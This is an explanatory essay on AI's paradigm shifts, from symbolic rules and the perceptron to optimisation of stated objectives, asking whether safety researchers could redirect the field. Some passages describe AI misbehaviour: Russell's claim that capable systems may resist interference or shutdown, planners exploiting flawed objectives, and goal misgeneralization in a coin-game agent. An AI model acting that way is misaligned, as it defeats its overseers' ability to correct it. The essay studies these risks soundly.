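# Past paradigm shifts in AI research as precedents for changing its direction

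## What is a paradigm in AI research, and why would anyone want to change the present one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, using language or recognising what is in a picture. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers have since changed their main way of working several times. From the 1960s to the 1980s most of them wrote explicit rules for a program to follow. In the 1990s many turned to statistics and estimated probabilities from data. Since the 2010s the leading method has been to train neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple units, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units. People in the field often call these changes "paradigm shifts". Some AI safety researchers now want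 another shift, away from systems that pursue a fixed objective as effectively as they can. The earlier shifts may offer evidence on whether anyone could bring that about on purpose.

### Paradigms, research programmes and model-types

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". In this narrow sense, a paradigm is a piece of work that other researchers copy. They draw new puzzles and methods from it and use it as the standard for judging answers. Kuhn also used the word more widely, for everything a scientific community shares, from theories and instruments to values (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). AlexNet is a clear example of the narrow kind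 in AI. This neural network far outperformed its rivals in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual image-classification competition. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) points out that researchers took this success as evidence that the same kind of model would do well on other types of problem.

Kuhn held that most science is "normal science", in which people solve puzzles with familiar tools and can reasonably expect to succeed. Expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as IF/THEN rules, fit this description well. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) lists Mycin, which reasoned about blood diseases, along with programs for accounting, tax planning, mineral prospecting and configuring computers. Each new field was a familiar kind of puzzle. Developers questioned the experts, wrote down their rules and let the program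 draw the inferences.

An anomaly is a puzzle that scientists repeatedly fail to solve within their paradigm. According to Kuhn, they ignore it or explain it away for as long as they can, rather than treat it as a refutation. Common sense was an anomaly for symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit symbols and hand-written rules that included expert systems. SHRDLU, an early success of symbolic AI, took commands and answered questions about a simulated world of blocks and pyramids. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) recalled the hope that larger and larger worlds of this sort would add up to human intelligence, and the problems that then began to surface. Dhar writes that expert systems also made common-sense errors, and that the Cyc project tried to correct them by teaching a machine common sense explicitly. It did not work as well as its designers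 had hoped. Cyc is one of the clearest examples of normal science in AI, because its designers responded to missing rules by writing more rules.

When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, a community loses confidence in its paradigm and becomes more willing to consider rival ideas. Kuhn calls this a crisis. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999. It also says that loss of faith in the old approaches made room for insect-like robots, genetic algorithms and simulated life. Attendance depends on money and fashion as well as researchers' convictions, so the decline is an imperfect measure of a crisis in Kuhn's sense.

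How a crisis ends matters to anyone who hopes to steer one. Kuhn held that no rule dictates how to weigh one solved puzzle against another, so reasonable scientists can disagree about whether a new paradigm should replace the old one. He still expected puzzle-solving power, not politics, to settle nearly every dispute in modern science. He gave outside conditions a smaller role. They could turn an anomaly into an acute crisis, as the state of the calendar did in Copernicus's time, and influence which alternatives were available to a reformer.

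The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that this made a scientific revolution look like a religious conversion, which is a little unfair, since Kuhn required a new paradigm to solve most of the troublesome puzzles and to keep much of the old one's power. But Lakatos (1973) offered a useful alternative in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk that described science as a contest of research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when a prediction fails. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, for example, a Newtonian kept the law of gravitation and checked how the atmosphere bends light, or calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the deviation. A programme is progressive while it predicts facts that nobody expected, such as the return of Halley's comet,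 and degenerating once its members only patch it to fit facts they already know. Scientists tend to move from degenerating programmes to progressive ones.

Symbolic AI had a hard core of this kind. Newell and Simon (1976) proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that the capacity to combine and manipulate symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart observed that Newell and Simon had turned an old philosophical picture of the mind into an empirical claim and based a research programme on it, in opposition to the idea that AI should model the brain. A program that failed for lack of common sense did not refute the hypothesis, because researchers could always blame the program's particular rules. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies the same scheme to research that uses artificial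 neural networks to study the brain, and judges that research by its record over time rather than by any single experiment.

Two of Lakatos's remarks apply to attempts to redirect a field. He argued that critics should treat new programmes leniently, because they may need decades to get off the ground, and that criticism alone does not bring down an old one: "there is no refutation without a better theory".

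Kuhn and Lakatos wrote about the natural sciences, and Dotan and Milli doubt that their terms fully apply to machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from data. Their own unit of analysis is the "model-type", a class of models that extract patterns from data in the same way, such as neural networks or decision trees. A researcher committed to a model-type favours it and treats improving it as the way to make progress. This commitment affects which problems she picks. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has done less well at causal and logical reasoning, so its adherents work on giving networks those abilities, although other model-types are often already better at such problems. Commitment also narrows the search for solutions. An adherent changes the number of layers or the function that each unit computes, and if the model still fails, she can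 blame a shortage of data or computing power, much as the Newtonian blames the atmosphere.

Their reason for wanting a new term is that AI methods are not theories. Newton's laws are true or false of the planets. A decision tree is a tool, and the hypotheses that surround it are researchers' bets on how well it will do. Dotan and Milli consider one possible exception, the idea that deep learning is a theory of how the brain works, and set it aside because most machine learning researchers care more about performance. The distinction has practical consequences. A failed prediction gives the holders of a theory at least some reason to doubt it, whereas a tool loses ground only to another tool that does the job better, and people can disagree about which job matters. (Dotan and Milli go on to argue that a dominant model-type tilts that judgement in its own favour.)

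### Three things that can shift

The term "model-type" covers only a system's method, which is too narrow for the question of safety. Decision trees and neural networks are different model-types, yet researchers typically fit both by reducing a numerical measure of error. It helps to separate three layers. The method is how a system acquires and represents knowledge, such as hand-written rules, statistical estimates, or neural networks. The objective framework is the practice of specifying a quantity and building the system, or its training procedure, to maximize or minimize that quantity. The standard of progress is what a research community accepts as evidence that one system improves on another.

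These layers do not all change at once. Dhar explains that people specified the model in an expert system, whereas the machine learning algorithms of the late 1980s and 1990s searched for a model that minimised a "loss function", a formula for the error in the system's predictions. Deep learning then replaced many of those methods but kept the loss function.

The standard of progress did change. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes symbolic programs as open to inspection step by step. It describes classical statistical learning as advancing through mathematical guarantees about performance on new data, and deep learning as advancing through scores on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a dataset and a scoring rule. Deep learning developers also optimise for the scores they use to measure progress. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers this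 as a conceptual sketch and does not count papers or practices to support it. The sketch is enough to show that a field can keep its objective framework while changing its methods and its idea of success. Safety researchers who want to replace fixed objectives are trying to change the part that stayed the same, so the best-known precedents may be a poor guide to their chances.

The main shifts since 1956 run as follows.

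| Years | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop gives the field its name | Nguyen |
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Game-playing programs search through possible moves; the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network, learns to recognise images | Dhar; Communications of the ACM |
| 1960s to 1980s | Symbolic AI dominates, and expert systems carry it into medicine and business | Dhar; Communications of the ACM |
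| Late 1980s and 1990s | Statistical methods rise: Judea Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* in 1988, and statistical parsing enters the mainstream of language research by about 1992 | Communications of the ACM |
| 2012 | AlexNet's result at ImageNet brings deep learning to the fore | Communications of the ACM |
| 2017 to 2023 | The transformer, a new network design, becomes the basis of large language models, networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT makes them famous | Dhar |
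| By 2026 | Developers refine language models with human feedback and build "agentic" systems that plan and act over long stretches | Nguyen |

### Whether there was a succession at all

In Dhar's history, each paradigm ran into a bottleneck and the next one broke through it. Haigh's history does not fit this pattern easily. The funding proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already listed "neuron nets", so neural networks did not arrive after symbolic AI. Leading symbolic researchers later defined the field to exclude them, and by the 1980s its textbooks no longer discussed them. Work on them continued elsewhere, much of it in engineering schools. Haigh draws on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who insists that pattern recognition had always been a largely separate research community and never a mere subfield of AI. The IBM group that pioneered statistical speech recognition did not present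 its work as AI either.

The separation was still visible in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and few accepted. By then the neural networks community had its own conference, founded in 1987, which was becoming much larger than the American AI association's meeting. Companies also kept using hand-written rules, under the name "business logic", after these had supposedly been replaced.

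AI research did change, however. Haigh rejects the writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that AI was applied statistics all along, because the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. Separate communities worked side by side, each with its own model results and standards, and the change came mainly as attention, money and finally the name "artificial intelligence" passed from one to another, rather than through the conversion of symbolic researchers. Kuhn thought that two paradigms could only rarely coexist peacefully in a mature science. Either AI is one of the rare cases, or it spent decades in what he regarded as the immature stage, when competing schools each follow something like their own paradigm.

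Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that symbolic and learned AI are best seen as competing paradigms, because both compute on a simplified model of the world. Symbolic systems keep the model sparse and rely on explicit reasoning, while modern networks put more computation into building a rich model and need less reasoning afterwards. Sun argues from a thought experiment about traffic lights and a broad sketch of computing's history, but says little about how researchers behaved, and they can still split into opposing camps when their methods lie on one continuum.

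Much of Kuhn's vocabulary still applies to AI, provided one says whose paradigm one means. Kuhn tied his definition to a community, and the communities of AI did have exemplary results, stubborn commitments and shared standards of success. But the picture of a single field that falls into crisis and converts does not fit. A paradigm in AI is the set of methods, model solutions and standards that one research community shares and builds on, and a shift is often a change in which community leads. To change the direction of AI research, sustaining a small rival community for decades could therefore matter more than persuading the majority.

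### The case for a change, and a test for steering

The safety case for a change of direction begins with the practice of building systems to optimise a stated objective, which Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, calls the "standard model" of AI. His main criticism is that such a system pursues what its builders wrote down, if necessary at the expense of whatever they left out, and that an omission does more damage as the system becomes more capable. Testing may not catch the problem in time. Nguyen argues that the safe design of highly capable systems concerns what they must not do, and that benchmark scores are not enough to show whether a system will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions. He adds that methods for controlling models' behavior have not kept pace with their capabilities. The anomalies that troubled symbolic AI were failures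 by the field's own standards, but this worry grows as the systems succeed, so researchers who accept the present standards have no crisis to respond to. Not everyone who shares the worry wants a new paradigm. Nguyen, for example, looks for the remedy largely in better concepts and theory within deep learning.

People also want to redirect AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Dotan and Milli are concerned with privacy, the environment and the centralisation of power, and they argue that fixing individual models will not be enough if the problem lies in the discipline as a whole. A test for steering therefore has to cover motive as well as effect. A shift counts as steered for safety if someone intended it, their action largely caused it, and their aim was safety. "Largely caused" means that without the action the shift would not have happened, or would have come much later or in a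 very different form. A funder who deliberately turns a field towards cheaper or more accurate systems has steered it, though not for safety, and this is still evidence that steering can work.

Two careers from Haigh's history show that some of the conditions can be met without the others. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1997, wanted to reinvigorate the field with robots that behave intelligently by interacting with their surroundings. He had the intention and an influential post, and the company he and his students founded put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into people's homes, but deep learning took the lead instead. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the Reagan administration's missile defence programme, and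 Canada became the centre of deep learning. His moral conviction thus had some influence on where the method developed. However, the rise of deep learning was not a shift steered for safety on this account, because the conviction concerned military work and Haigh gives no indication that Hinton chose neural networks to make AI safer.

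## How did optimising a stated goal become the default in AI?

People stated objectives and looked for the best way to achieve them long before they had computers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, begins the history with Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, later proposed averaging "utility" instead of money, where utility is the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it. AI researchers adopted this approach in the mid-twentieth century, largely from engineers, economists and mathematicians working on other problems, such as shooting down aircraft and managing inventory.

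### Purpose as feedback

In the 1940s, purpose was a discredited concept in science because it seemed to imply that later events cause earlier ones. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave the word a mechanical meaning. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal show how far off the device is and the device acts to reduce that error. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. Although a clock is designed for a purpose, it doesn't work this way because its hands are not moving towards any final state.

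Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay describes a similar problem, in which a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

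The torpedo has a goal but hardly optimises, because it only corrects a single error and doesn't compare alternatives or weigh their chances. Other people supplied the theory for doing that.

### The mathematics of the best choice

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied much of it in 1944. In their theory an agent ranks actions by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as

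$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it only 4. Anyone who writes a utility function for a machine therefore has to get right how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

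Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave a reason to think in these terms at all. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value the agent can be described as maximising. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles;
- transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C;
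- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known objection to the idea that every rational agent has a utility function inside it. The objection is that an agent can be represented as maximising utility without actually doing so. The same preferences also fit a description in which the agent has incoherent beliefs and maximises something else.

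Most practical problems involve a series of decisions, each of which alters the situation for the next. An obvious approach is to list every possible sequence and pick the best, but ten decisions with ten options each already give ten billion sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, found a way round this. A planner does not need the whole sequence in advance, only a rule that says what to do in whatever state the system is in now. Such a rule is a "policy", and an optimal policy is the one that does best by "some preassigned criterion". Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must themselves be optimal for the state it led to. If $f_N(p)$ is the best return obtainable from state $p$ with $N$ decisions left, and $T_k(p)$ is the state that decision $k$ produces, then

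$$f_N(p)=\max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p))$$

The planner solves the one-step problem first and works backwards. Where chance affects the result, the planner maximises an average.

One of Bellman's examples shows why it helps to look ahead. A miner owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in a mine or wrecks the machine. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Anaconda holds 100 kilograms and the machine extracts half with probability 0.8, while Bonanza holds 60 kilograms and the machine extracts half with probability 0.9. The first use yields more at Anaconda, 40 kilograms on average against 27. But mining Anaconda and then Bonanza yields 61.6 kilograms on average, while the reverse order yields 63, because the machine is more likely to survive the first use.

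Bellman expected dynamic programming to be useful for production lines, medical clinics, university investments, department stores and military inventories. In each case, someone has to choose what to optimise before the mathematics can start. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) then treated feedback control as a multistage decision process too, which made steering a missile the same kind of problem as stocking a warehouse. Their methods were suited to fast digital computers.

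By then several disciplines were optimising a stated objective, though they had different names for it. Russell points out that control theorists minimise a cost, operations researchers maximise a reward, statisticians minimise an expected loss and economists maximise utility or welfare. AI researchers who borrowed tools from any of these fields also adopted the assumption that somebody has already stated the objective.

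### From goals to utilities

The General Problem Solver, the first well-known AI program built around goals, owed little to this mathematics. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on it in the late 1950s, partly to find general mechanisms of problem-solving and partly to model how people solve problems. The program used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it made removing the obstacle a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce, but the car will not start, so getting it repaired becomes the next goal.

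A goal of this sort is a state to reach, not a number to maximise, so the program stops when it gets there. Simon, in his work on human decisions, had coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* brought goals and the mathematics of optimisation together for students in 1995. Its jacket called it "the intelligent agent book", an agent being anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh notes that Russell and Norvig made agents "the unifying theme" and arranged them in four classes. In a delivery van, a simple reflex agent would brake when the light ahead is red. An agent of the second class would also keep track of what it cannot currently see, such as a cyclist who has passed behind a lorry. A goal-based agent would work out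 a route to an address, and a utility-based agent would compare all the routes to that address, weighing time, fuel and risk. The utility-based class ranks highest because a goal only separates success from failure, which does not help an agent choose when goals conflict or when none is certain to be met.

Haigh calls this a departure from the orthodoxy of the 1980s. He says earlier AI textbooks had not discussed economics and operations research, although those fields shared AI's interest in search and optimisation. Russell, however, opens his 2022 essay by saying that AI has worked within the standard model since its inception. The two accounts are compatible if "standard model" covers any system with a stated goal, since the General Problem Solver had one, but they conflict if it means maximising a quantity. In that stricter sense, the standard model became the common framework for the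 whole field only in the 1990s. Russell, who later became its best-known critic, co-wrote the textbook that taught it to undergraduates around the world.

### The claim that reward is enough

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward, takes this framework furthest. The system looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

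$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible outcomes, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 8.1 two steps later and as about 0.05 fifty steps later. The discount factor is part of the objective, so at 0.9 an agent will accept serious damage fifty steps away for a trivial gain now.

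Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and suggested that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could by itself produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. In one of their examples, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. The proposal is a conjecture, as the paper offers neither a proof nor an experiment in which all these abilities emerge from a single reward.

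Some critics reject using a single number to represent an agent's goals. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that intelligent agents often pursue several objectives at once, and that a list of separate rewards represents these better and more safely than one total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about utility in general. Assigning utilities forces a comparison between the good in an ascetic monk's life and the good in a happy libertine's, though there may be no right answer about which contains more.

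David Abel and colleagues raised a more technical objection in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), proving that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot on a grid might be told to go in any direction it likes, from any square, but never to change direction. The reward has to make all four directions equally good in every square, which makes zigzagging as good as going straight. Adding the robot's last move to the state solves this particular problem, so the objection does not refute the hypothesis, but it shows that the hypothesis depends on what the state includes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that the hypothesis holds under what are essentially the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further one about time. These axioms require all options to be ranked,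 so anyone who thinks that people can reasonably leave some unranked will not accept that the hypothesis covers all human goals.

Even if some reward function expresses what a person wants, the person may not be able to write it down, so the existence of such a function does not guarantee safety.

### What the objective leaves out

By 1960, Wiener was worried about giving machines a purpose, an idea he had helped to introduce in 1943. He had learned from a checkers program that machines could surpass their designers. The program adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board according to which weights had accompanied wins in past games, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

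In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the games' rules for victory do not match what the country wants. Wiener was as concerned with the machine's speed as with the wording of its goal. A badly stated goal does little harm if somebody can notice the mistake and step in, but a fast machine may finish before its owner knows enough to intervene.

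Suppose a delivery company has a planning program whose objective is to maximise the number of parcels delivered per day. Plan A delivers 100 parcels with no accidents, and plan B delivers 105 with two accidents. The program picks plan B because it delivers more parcels and the objective doesn't count accidents.

The programmer can repair this by subtracting a penalty $w$ for each accident. Plan A still scores 100 and plan B now scores $105-2w$, so plan A wins only if $w$ is more than 2.5. With $w$ at 2, the objective penalises accidents but the program still picks plan B, by 101 to 100. As in the umbrella problem, the programmer has ranked the outcomes correctly but misjudged how much better one is than another. With $w$ at 3, plan A wins by 100 to 99. Then the company buys a better planner, which searches more widely and finds plan C, with 140 parcels, ten accidents and a score of 110.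 The objective was just as faulty before, but the old planner did not search widely enough to find a plan that exploited it.

Forbidding accidents altogether would rule out plans B and C, but the choice of route would then depend heavily on how the program counts accidents. If it counts reports, it will favour routes where people report fewer accidents.

The parcel example supports Russell's warning about omissions. He argues that outside the laboratory, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. He also claims that a sufficiently capable machine will take steps in advance to make sure it achieves its objective, for example by acquiring resources or preventing interference. The parcel example does not support this second claim, because the planner ranks delivery plans, and a delivery plan cannot affect whether the planner is switched off. The second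 claim applies to far fewer systems, since it requires a system that can represent people's attempts to stop it and act on them.

Another of Russell's essays, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives social media as an everyday example. It argues that algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable rather than simply to serve their tastes, and suggests only that this may be contributing to polarisation. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin, as the essay cites a magazine article that Russell co-wrote.

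In the same essay, Russell traces the basic mistake to the definition of intelligence. He argues that we can reasonably call people intelligent for achieving their own objectives, because they are entitled to pursue them, but that machines have no such entitlement and should pursue our objectives, which they will usually be unsure about. He finds it strange that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world in the 1980s but mostly kept treating the objective as certain. They did so even in problems such as recommending a medical treatment, where patients, relatives, insurers and taxpayers may want different things.

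A machine that is uncertain about its objective can do better by asking what people want than by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose an accident is equally likely to be worth 1 parcel or 3. A planner that uses the average, 2, picks plan B, with a score of 101. If it asks the manager first and the answer is 1, it picks plan B and scores 103. If the answer is 3, it picks plan A and scores 100. Asking therefore gives an average score of 101.5. A planner with a fixed objective has nothing to gain by asking. Russell wants to build machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

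### Did anyone choose it?

A sceptic can reply that nobody ever adopted the standard model. Hardly any researcher would defend the view that people should write down their goals once and with certainty. Algorithms for search, logic, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning all need some specification of what counts as a solution, because without one nobody could say what the algorithm was for or whether it worked. On this view, Russell has only described a convenient feature that the field's methods share, and has mistaken it for a principle that researchers believe in.

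AI's commitment to fixed objectives was mostly unplanned. Bellman wanted to solve scheduling problems, and none of the researchers discussed so far set out to make that commitment. Some deliberate choices did contribute, though. According to Russell, some early researchers wanted to emulate human cognition, but the idea of intelligence as rational action prevailed. Russell and Norvig chose to organise a whole textbook around that idea. Researchers may also have neglected uncertain objectives for a practical reason rather than because of a blind spot, since for the systems of the time they would have added complexity and brought little clear benefit.

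The reply fails as a defence of the framework, because the planner picks plan B whether or not anybody decided that planners should work this way. But it does make a deliberate change look harder. The standard model grew out of the way researchers state problems and check solutions, so there is no committee for reformers to persuade. They will have to offer a different way of doing both that is about as easy to use. Human-robot interaction is one of the few areas where researchers have had to try, because people who work with robots often cannot write down what they want.

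### Optimisation in training and in use

Whether the framework survived every change of method depends on what counts as optimising and on when it happens.

| System | What people specify | Where the optimising happens |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | A goal state | Nowhere: it searches until it reaches the goal |
| Expert system | Rules taken from specialists | Nowhere: it applies the rules |
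| Route finder | A destination and a cost for each road | In use |
| Spam filter that learns from data | Labelled emails and a measure of error | In training |
| AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world champion in 2017 | The rules of Go and a reward for winning | In training and in use |

Every entry in the table involves specifying a task in advance, but only some involve maximising or minimising a quantity. Early game-playing programs and operations research already did this, though expert systems mostly did not. The practice became general only as learning from data replaced hand-written rules, and deep learning continued it. So the objective framework has changed at least once in AI's history, from goals and rules towards quantities, as a by-product of a change of method.

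The route finder plans while in use and the spam filter does not, a difference that matters for safety. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filter to reduce its errors on labelled emails. Once in use, the filter only sorts each message. It does not predict what will happen next or search for another way to block an email that somebody has moved out of the spam folder. The route finder may never have been trained, but it compares the outcomes of possible routes every time it runs, so if a road closes, it finds another way to the same place.

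Rosenblueth and colleagues had made much the same distinction with their clock and their torpedo. Optimisation produced the spam filter, as a designer's purpose produced the clock, but it does not follow that either pursues anything. Much of Russell's critique concerns systems like the torpedo, which choose actions for their expected results. A spam filter with a badly chosen measure of error will make bad decisions, which can be serious if many people depend on it, but it will not work around their efforts to correct it.

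It can be hard to tell which kind of system one has. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by what an observer can read into behaviour. This definition faces the same objection as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since one can describe almost any consistent behaviour as maximising something. A better test is to block the system's path and see whether it finds another route to the same result. Researchers still disagree about how far large language models pass this test.

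Training can also produce a system that pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still get through the level, and the reward had been correct throughout, but in training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same score. The delivery company could likewise give accidents exactly the right weight, train a planner on that objective and still end up with one that pursues something else when conditions change.

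## How did neural networks and expert systems lose their support?

People have deliberately tried to stop an AI method, although nobody decided that AI should optimise stated objectives. In the 1960s two critics of neural networks set out to end research on them, and for nearly two decades the leading American AI laboratories did hardly any. Symbolic AI benefited, but later it too lost money and prestige, in Britain after 1973 and more widely after 1987.

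### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, a machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence.

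*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, points out that the demonstration showed little. The machine compared patterns by their overlap on its grid of sensors. It had not learned what a square was, and could not have recognised one that it had seen only in another position. Rosenblatt admitted this in print. He compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen problems that his machines had yet to solve.

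The Mark I, the version his team built, had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit took signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed wiring. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the outputs, which is why people now call the machine a single-layer network. An output unit multiplied each signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could sort the training examples correctly, his procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

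For some tasks, however, no such weights exist. The smallest example is "exclusive or", or XOR, in which a unit with two inputs has to switch on when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the unit has to satisfy four conditions, one for each pair of inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0\le\theta\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1>\theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2>\theta\\
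(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1+w_2\le\theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. The first condition means $\theta$ is not negative, so $2\theta\geq\theta$ and therefore $w_1+w_2>\theta$. This contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot find values that satisfy all four.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, this "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. Its connection to the output has a weight of −2, the direct connections from the inputs to the output have weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. With both on, it receives $1+1-2=0$ and stays off.

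Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins discussed XOR and layered networks in a review of the field, but they lacked a reliable way to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. In a single-layer network, every adjustable connection leads straight to an output, so it is easy to work out how to correct an error. With a hidden unit, the error may come from the connections going into it or from the one coming out, and nobody had a general rule for dividing the correction between them.

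### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been at school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks himself before turning to symbolic AI. The two men were well known for quarrelling at conferences. In about 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began a detailed study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Minsky later said that they had set out to kill the perceptron, and both men mentioned that they were concerned about neural networks attracting research money.

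A machine like the Mark I can compute XOR, because an association unit wired to both inputs can play the part of the hidden unit. So Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the picture at least one association unit must be wired to before the machine can do a given task. They called this number the "order" of the task. They proved that the order of parity, telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, is the number of points in the whole picture. (With two points, parity is the same as XOR.) Each of the Mark I's association units was wired to at most 40 of the 400 points, so nobody could have trained the machine to judge the parity of the full grid. They also proved that the order of connectedness, telling whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Perceptrons were meant to combine many simple local observations, so using a unit wired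 to the whole picture defeats their purpose. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily.

These proofs are about networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with several such layers, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

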